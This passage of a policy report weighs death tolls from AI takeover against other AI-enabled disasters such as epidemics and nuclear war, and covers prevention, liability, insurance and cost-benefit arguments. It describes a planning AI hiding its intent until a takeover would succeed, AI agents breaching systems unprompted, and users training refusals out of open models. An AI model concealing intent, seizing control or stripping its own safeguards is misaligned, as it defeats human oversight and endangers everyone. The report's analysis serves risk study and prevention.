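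Levin compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents. He says most accidents kill nobody, and roughly half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board. Few kill around a third or half of the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces an impact that about half the passengers survive.

The analogy is weak because everyone on an aircraft goes through the same crash within seconds, whereas humanity is spread across several continents, and a disaster that destroys one city may leave another untouched. Disasters that strike whole populations have often killed a large share of people but not everyone. The Black Death killed 27% of humanity, and Khmer Rouge rule killed between 13% and 30% of Cambodians. However, an AI could search for survivors, unlike a plague, and could have superhuman abilities, unlike any human regime, so these precedents may understate the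 chance that a deliberate extermination would be complete.

Levin's middle category is also much wider than his analogy suggests, since it runs from about 82 million deaths to 8.1 billion. The largest nuclear war in Xia and Robock's study would immediately kill about 4% of humanity, so a takeover that set off such a war would belong in the middle category even if the AI systems killed nobody else. Even if few takeovers would kill half of humanity, many could still kill one person in 20.

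Levin points out that within a few decades of destroying Hiroshima, humans had enough nuclear weapons to destroy a city centre tens of thousands of times over. He expects AI systems to pass just as quickly through the stage where they could kill some people but not everyone. But the ability to kill everyone doesn't determine how many people die, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

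His argument about irrational AI is more persuasive. He says that when current systems defy people, they have usually become confused or deliberately malicious. A superintelligence in such a state might kill everyone without considering how few resources it would need to spare them, but it might also be less able to carry out a takeover.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

In 2023 Christiano estimated the chance of a takeover separately from the chance that most humans would die. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces his main estimates. His estimates for mass death and for humanity's future cover the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

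| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| AI systems that other AI systems build take over later | 7% |
| Any AI takeover (the sum of the two above) | 22% |
| Most humans die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some way | 46% |

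Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance that most humans would die if AI took over. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, but Christiano said almost all of his takeover probability fell within the same ten years.

Christiano's 50% is the chance that more than half of humanity dies, while Greenblatt's figure is the average share of people killed. Neither is a probability of extinction. If every takeover killed 60% of people, Christiano's figure would be 100% and Greenblatt's would be 60%. Christiano said, however, that the two were fairly close in his own view.

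Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He said his answer to one of these questions might be 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, and that only the 15% was related to his job. Almost half of his estimated risk of mass death came from causes other than AI takeover (9%, compared with 11% for takeover).

### Which assumptions matter most?

Much of the disagreement is over how likely AI systems are to have any motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts the chance at 85%. A reader who shared many of his intuitions told Redwood Research that he couldn't go above 10% to 15%, most of it from trade with aliens. The table shows Greenblatt's calculation for industrial expansion with different values. It leaves out his small allowance for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly.

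| Chance of at least a slight motive | Chance that the motive is enough | Chance that expansion kills a large share of people |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 28% |
| 85% | 50% | 58% |
| 50% | 85% | 58% |
| 12.5% | 85% | 89% |

The last row uses the reader's figure, and that change alone brings the result close to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. The second row assumes that impatience, competition or irrationality would override a slight motive half the time. None of these inputs comes from an experiment, and even one person's estimates can change a lot. A commenter on Soares's essay, apparently Greenblatt, first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered it to about a third and later to 20%.

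Expected deaths may depend more on the probability of a complete takeover than on this spread. If that probability is 10%, Greenblatt's estimate implies about 410 million expected deaths. If a takeover were certain to kill everyone, the figure would double to 820 million. A tenfold change in the probability of takeover, up or down, would change either figure tenfold.

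## How do the pathways differ, and what does that change about prevention?

People could recover from most of the disasters that AI might cause and change the rules before the next one, but they could do neither after a complete takeover. A measure that works against frequent accidents may therefore be useless against a takeover, which can happen only once.

The table compares the pathways. The typical toll is the number of deaths if the event happens. Most entries are judgements rather than measurements.

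| Pathway | Typical toll | Ceiling | Can it recur? | Warning | Who must act | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic started by a small group | About 1 million | Nearly everyone, and RAND could not rule out extinction | Yes | Little before release | AI developers, DNA suppliers, health agencies | Likely, unless almost everyone dies |
| Chemical, conventional or cyber attack | Tens to hundreds | Low millions, in a long national blackout | Yes | Sometimes, from police or intelligence | AI developers, police, utilities | Almost certain |
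| Mass killing by a state | Hundreds of thousands to millions | A large share of a country, or more under a world regime | Yes | Often months or years | Officials, soldiers, other governments | Likely for the country, less so for the targeted group |
| Nuclear war after an AI error | Tens to hundreds of millions | Billions, if the famine forecasts are right | Yes | Minutes to days | Nuclear-armed states | Uncertain and slow |
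| Industrial-style accident | Up to hundreds | Hundreds of thousands at one site, perhaps more from scattered errors | Yes | Near misses, if someone records them | Operators, AI developers, regulators | Almost certain |
| Failed or partial takeover | Unknown | Billions | Yes | Perhaps smaller incidents | AI developers, governments | Likely after a failed attempt, uncertain after a partial takeover |
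| Complete takeover | Half of humanity, on Greenblatt's estimate | Everyone | No | Perhaps none that people recognise | AI developers and governments, beforehand | Not by human effort |

Whether people can learn from a failure depends on whether that kind of disaster can recur. If an attacker got round a model's safeguards and caused an epidemic, developers could close the gap before the next attempt. But a safeguard against complete takeover has to work the first time. Small risks that recur every year also add up. If the chance of an epidemic is 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 26%.

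The people who can prevent each disaster also differ. A few companies could make it much harder for lone attackers to get help from AI with a virus, but no company can stop a government from training its own models and using them against a minority.

Recovery depends on more than the number of survivors. After the Black Death, Europe took more than a century to regain its earlier population, but its towns, universities and governments continued. A complete AI takeover that killed only 5% of people could be harder to recover from, because the survivors would not control what happened next.

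### An illustrative break-even calculation

On Righetti's central estimate, AI help for lone attackers would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year from epidemics, or 120,000 over a decade. If a complete takeover would kill half of 8 billion people, the toll would be 4 billion. The two dangers have the same expected toll when the probability of takeover is:

120,000 ÷ 4,000,000,000 = 0.00003, or 0.003% per decade

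That is about one chance in 33,000. Both inputs are uncertain, so the next table repeats the calculation with other values. The figure of 50,000 is roughly the mean that Righetti's intervals imply, and 300,000 is near the top of his range.

| Deaths a year that AI adds through epidemics | Takeover kills 5% of people | Takeover kills half | Takeover kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0015% |
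| 50,000 | 0.13% | 0.013% | 0.006% |
| 300,000 | 0.75% | 0.075% | 0.038% |

Even forecasters who worry little about AI give probabilities in this range. In 2022, superforecasters estimated a 0.03% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2050. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 86,000 expected deaths a year, seven times Righetti's 12,000. AI could also cause extinction without taking over, so this figure is not for takeover alone.

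The next dollar spent on prevention may save more lives if it goes towards a danger with a smaller expected toll than takeover. If the chance of takeover is 0.1% a decade, takeover accounts for 4 million expected deaths, 33 times as many as AI-assisted epidemics. Research that removed 1% of the takeover risk would prevent 40,000 expected deaths. Safeguards that removed 90% of the added epidemic risk, about what experts surveyed on biosecurity expected, would prevent 108,000. To choose between such measures, an official needs to know how much each would reduce the danger and what it would cost, and there is hardly any evidence about either for takeover.

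### Should speculative probabilities decide?

Critics object to letting such small probabilities set priorities, because nobody can tell 0.003% from 0.0003%. Otherwise, anyone could claim a share of the budget by describing a disaster that would kill billions. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to pay, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has positive expected value.

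One reply is that a bare assertion deserves a much lower probability than a danger with a plausible mechanism and some evidence. AI agents have already broken into computer systems without instruction, while the stranger has offered no evidence. The people most worried about takeover also don't think its probability is tiny. Christiano's 10% for the next year is more than 3,000 times the break-even figure of 0.003% for a whole decade. His number may be far too high, but anyone who puts the ten-year risk below 0.003% must be more than 99.997% sure that no takeover will happen in that time.

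Doubting the argument for a risk lowers the estimated probability, but not necessarily to a negligible level. If an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the case for a 1% risk is sound, and otherwise sees no risk, her overall estimate is 0.1%, which is still 33 times the break-even figure.

The objection that a measure might do harm is harder to answer. A law that slowed careful developers could put careless ones in the lead. If a measure has a 51% chance of cutting the risk of takeover by 0.01 percentage points and a 49% chance of raising it by as much, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Enormous stakes make such a measure look valuable even when nobody has a good reason to think it will help. It therefore makes sense to favour measures that would help under several different assumptions, and to spend some of the money on finding out whether the others help or harm. The independent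 underwriters that Carpenter and colleagues propose could also check such estimates before anyone acted on them.

### Matching measures to pathways

Safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders mainly work against individuals and small groups. The model safeguards are much easier to remove than to build. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that training a model to refuse cleverly disguised requests usually takes more than a million hours of processing on AI chips. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a user can train the refusals away for a few thousand dollars at most. He said a search of Hugging Face would find about 15,000 models altered this way.

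Some attackers will therefore get through, so governments also need defences that work after a release. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, list better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics. They also suggest a network to monitor American waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. It would cost about $18 billion to set up and $10 billion a year to run. These defences would also help against natural epidemics and laboratory leaks, so their value depends less on forecasts about AI.

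Preventing mass killing by states requires limits on weapons and on concentrated power. A country could require several independent officials to approve the use of force by autonomous weapons, or ban weapons that target people by ethnicity. Such limits have to exist before anyone seizes power, because a ruler who controls the army and the courts can repeal them.

Crisis communication is suited to preventing wars that neither side wants. A direct line between two leaders lets one explain to the other that a launch was an accident. Shulman and Thornley also recommend that the United States stop keeping its land-based missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, and that governments promise not to conduct cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. These measures give leaders more time to discover that an alarm was false. They would do nothing to stop a terrorist or a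 ruler who intends to kill.

Slowing AI development is most relevant to preventing takeover, because it gives researchers time to make AI systems safer before those systems could defeat people. It works poorly if only careful developers slow down. Shulman and Thornley point out that the developers who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging their own system safe, the chance that at least one would release a dangerous system would be 41%.

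If AI medicine would save 100,000 people a year, delaying it for a year would lead to 100,000 deaths. To offset these, the delay would have to cut the chance of a takeover that kills 4 billion people by 0.0025 percentage points. Anyone who puts that chance at several per cent will find the delay easily worthwhile, provided that it does reduce the danger.

### Where liability and insurance stop working

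A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem of frontier AI, which is that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits while strangers who never agreed to the risk bear most of it. He was responding to three researchers who saw liability as a stopgap until governments had proper regulations.

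Liability is suited to accidents that a company can pay for. If a hospital's AI system kills 20 patients, their families can identify the developer, sue it and collect damages. The developer can buy insurance, and the insurer can charge more if it finds the developer's testing careless. Payment can still fall far short of the harm. In 1989, Union Carbide settled the claims over the Bhopal gas leak for $470 million. That would be about $124,000 for each of the 3,787 deaths the state government recorded, if none of the money went to the injured.

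The incentive weakens once the harm exceeds what a company owns, which makes the company what lawyers call "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so society would gain if the developer spent $3 billion on a precaution that removed the danger. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and it does better by skipping the precaution.

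Insurance raises the limit only a little. The largest commercial policies for airlines and nuclear operators cover a few billion dollars each, and even a company with several could probably not get more than about $20 billion in total. At $11.8 million a life, a US Department of Transportation figure, that would pay for about 1,700 deaths. One epidemic with Righetti's average toll of 2.5 million deaths would cause a loss of about $30 trillion. Existing policies also almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

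Weil accepts in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages when a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In the example above, suppose the flaw in the model causes 20 small accidents for every catastrophe. A catastrophe would leave $900 billion unpaid, so the court adds a twentieth of that, $45 billion, to the damages for each small accident. The developer's expected loss rises from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the $3 billion precaution becomes worthwhile.

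The method depends on a court's estimate of how often small accidents precede a catastrophe. If there are only two for every catastrophe, the extra damages come to $450 billion per accident, which the developer can't pay either. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that accidents linked to the worst dangers may be hard to find. A company might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large danger. Weil acknowledges this in the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and says the damages should depend heavily on how closely preventing the small accident is tied to preventing the catastrophe.

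*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) identifies further limits on what liability can prevent. If no accident precedes a catastrophe, courts have nothing to punish before it happens. Developers might move to countries with weaker laws. Many governments are immune from lawsuits, and officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages. Liability is therefore of little use against nuclear war or mass killing by a state. It also does little to encourage safety research that every company could copy, which may need subsidies or prizes.

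The nuclear industry's liability rules offer a partial solution. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers of frontier models be strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, so they would pay even if they had taken reasonable care. Their liability would be capped, nobody else would be liable, and they would have to carry insurance. The rules would cover near misses as well as actual disasters. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation. American nuclear operators work under similar rules, with insurance and a shared fund that together cover about $16 billion per accident.

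A cap, however, leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that governments act as insurers of last resort and charge developers according to the danger they create. The charge could discourage recklessness even if the government could never pay the claims, as after an existential catastrophe. But officials would have to set the charge with the same lack of evidence that courts face.

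By February 2026, Weil's framework combined strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability can raise insurance prices so much that it hurts the people it should protect. That is a good reason to limit strict liability to catastrophic accidents rather than apply it to every chatbot mistake.

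### Does ordinary cost-benefit analysis justify large spending?

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if it cares only about people alive today. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. They project that their proposed measures would reduce the chance by at least 0.1 percentage points and cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

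They then apply the method that American agencies use for road safety and pollution:

- A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the measures would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the transport department's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
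- If all the benefit comes after ten years, and a benefit loses 7% of its value for each year of delay, it is worth $646 billion today.

The value placed on a life is based on what people pay to reduce small risks, for instance by accepting lower wages for a safer job. Americans alive in 2025 would gain about 80% of the life-years saved, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the total benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

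The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They support it by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ wherever we are uncertain about our own, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.062 percentage points. That is only about a thirtieth of the risk if the risk is 1.85% a decade, but a third if the risk is a tenth as high.

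The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. Ord's 10% estimate for AI is the chance that humanity permanently loses its potential, which could happen without 5 billion deaths. If the average catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity instead, the cautious calculation would give a benefit of only $117 billion, and the programme would fail the test. The more realistic assumptions would still give a benefit of about $1.4 trillion.

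The case for the pandemic measures is much more secure because it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. Economists have estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. About one pandemic that bad has occurred per century, so the yearly chance is roughly 1%. Cutting it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures would cost. Takeover has no precedent to support a similar estimate, but the AI measures are also cheap. To justify a cost of $10 billion, they would have to cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by about one in 65,000.

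Some supporters of prevention doubt that putting prices on lives is a good way to campaign for it, because doing so bores or repels many voters. Shulman and Thornley are proposing a test for which measures to fund, and campaigners could still use other arguments in public. Their calculation also leaves out people in other countries, who would receive most of the benefit. They suggest that if a $1 trillion measure was too expensive for the United States alone, several countries could share the cost.

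### Is extinction far worse than 99% dying?

In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would disagree.

His reason was that the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the survivors of the first war rebuilt civilisation, nearly all of its history could still happen. Parfit thought classical utilitarians would agree with him because they would regret the loss of future happiness. He thought people with very different values would agree too. They care most about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and extinction would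 end all three before their highest achievements.

If Parfit is right, pathways that could kill everyone deserve far more attention than their expected deaths alone would justify. Survivable disasters also matter more if they might prevent recovery. A catastrophe that killed 99% of people and had a one in ten chance of ending civilisation for good would carry a tenth of the expected long-term loss from extinction. If such catastrophes were also ten times as likely as extinction, the two would matter equally for the long term.

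One way to resist the conclusion is to deny that adding people makes the world better. Roberts (2025) argues in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that when a couple is deciding whether to have a third child, the world without the child is exactly as good as the world with it, if all else is equal. On that view, dying would still be terrible for the last 1%, but the absence of later generations would not be a further loss.

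Parfit argued against views that count only what is good or bad for particular people. If we use up the Earth's resources, people in 200 years may have worse lives than others would have had in their place. But our policy also changes who meets whom and which children are born, so those people would never have existed without it. The policy therefore makes none of them worse off, although it still seems wrong. Parfit concluded that morality must also consider the quality and number of lives, whoever lives them, but he admitted that he had not found a theory that did this without absurd results. Roberts's neutrality also doesn't deal with the value of science and art, which doesn't depend on whether each new life makes the world better.

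Most people seem to share the view that Parfit rejected. According to the British Psychological Society, researchers asked 1,251 Britons about a version of his question in which 80% or 100% of people die. In the group that got the plain version, fewer than a quarter thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater than that between no catastrophe and 80% dying. In another group, which was told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future, about three-quarters agreed with Parfit. Many people may therefore disagree with him more about whether the future will be good than about its value.

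Shulman and Thornley object on political grounds to basing policy on the view that extinction is overwhelmingly worse than anything else. On that view, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens to reduce the risk even slightly. It might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, or pay scientists large salaries not to work on slightly dangerous technologies. Voters would soon remove such a government. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by almost as much. Concern for the distant future would then justify a few extra projects that do little for people today, such as refuges for rebuilding civilisation, as far as people are willing to pay for them.

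This shows that a democracy is unlikely to act on Parfit's argument in full, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is true. A private donor who accepts the argument could still put preventing extinction first.

### Does the share who die in a takeover matter?

In his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt says that what people do about an AI takeover should barely depend on whether they expect it to kill 25% of people or 90%, or whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or 90%. Even if everyone survived, humans would have lost control, and he expects that to make the long-run future much less good.

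The argument is convincing for people who give great weight to the distant future and think humans would use it much better than AI systems would. A government that follows Shulman and Thornley's method has reason to disagree. On their cautious assumptions, a programme whose only effect was to lower the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $294 billion if a takeover killed 25% of people and about $1.06 trillion if it killed 90%. If the programme cost $400 billion, it would pass a cost-benefit test only in the second case.

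Someone who values humanity's survival more than its control of the future would also disagree, since a 10% chance of extinction is much better than a 90% chance. So would someone deciding how to spend money, because some measures, as Greenblatt himself notes, could reduce deaths during takeover attempts without preventing takeover in the long run. Stockpiles of protective equipment, for example, might save many people from a biological weapon. They are worth much more if the takeover itself would kill many people than if most deaths would come from industrial expansion afterwards.

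### Do warning events make larger disasters less likely?

Many people expect a smaller AI disaster to frighten governments into preventing a larger one. History gives mixed support to this hope.

After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its laws so that laboratories could get new tests approved quickly and health officials could trace infected people. In 2020, COVID-19 killed about 18 in every million South Koreans, compared with about 1,000 in every million Americans. Other differences between the countries contributed to the gap, but the MERS outbreak had exposed faults that mattered again when a similar virus arrived.

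A warning is much less useful if people misread it. In June 1994, the cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto, Japan, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. Police suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. Nine months later, the cult attacked the Tokyo subway. After an AI-assisted attack, investigators might also blame the wrong group or fail to discover that a model had helped.

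Government responses can also create new dangers. Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001. American spending on civilian biodefence rose from about $600 million that year to over $4 billion in 2002, and many more laboratories began to handle dangerous pathogens. The FBI later concluded that the attacker had worked in an army biodefence laboratory, so the response had given more people the kind of access that made the attack possible.

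Even an enormous disaster may not lead to much prevention. After COVID-19, the Biden administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats, but Congress did not approve the plan. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 led within a year to a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which made an accidental war less likely. But the world's stock of nuclear warheads more than doubled by 1986, making any war potentially deadlier.

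A warning event is also evidence that the danger is greater than people thought. Suppose officials consider two possibilities equally likely. In the first, each year has a 20% chance of a small AI disaster and a 1% chance of a large one. In the second, the chances are 2% and 0.1%. Officials should then estimate the yearly chance of a large disaster at 0.55%, the average of the two. If a small disaster happens within a year, they should be about 91% sure that the first possibility is true and raise their estimate to 0.92%. Reforms would have to cut the danger by 40% just to bring the estimate back to 0.55%.

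Warning events are least dependable for takeover, because a system able to plan might expect a failed attempt to provoke a crackdown and wait until it was likely to win. Less capable or less patient systems might still reveal themselves. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the year's breaches by AI agents had provoked a reckoning among the public and policymakers. Those breaches had no reported deaths, so a warning event can have an effect even if nobody dies.

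*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article of 9 October, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. It said many insiders, none of them named, expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

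Later versions added emphasis but no independent evidence of the planning. Tech Times UK's *AI Companies Reportedly Expect a Major Disaster Within 12 Months* (2026) attributes the expectation to the companies in its headline, but the article attributes it to unnamed sources and says it is not a verified forecast. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* puts "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" in its headline. That phrase comes from a separate warning in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet. Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called that idea "far-fetched". None of the three articles gives a probability or a death toll, so they are weak evidence that a mass-casualty event is close.

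According to Curi, the planners expected Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly after a disaster, but thought the economy's dependence on AI investment would make that difficult. Open models that people had already downloaded would also remain in use. The companies reportedly knew that regulation could not pass at the time, and were educating members of Congress to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. Lawmakers had already proposed a pause in advanced AI development, a ban on superintelligence and a compulsory off-switch.

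Preparation of this kind could make a later disaster less likely, because legislators in a crisis tend to use whatever proposals are ready. The Belfer Center researchers wrote their pre-mortem partly to speed up an informed debate after a first attack and help prevent a second or third. But the companies would have to pay for strict rules, so their proposals may be weaker than the danger requires. Legislators would depend less on the companies if independent researchers and government agencies had drafted alternatives before the disaster.
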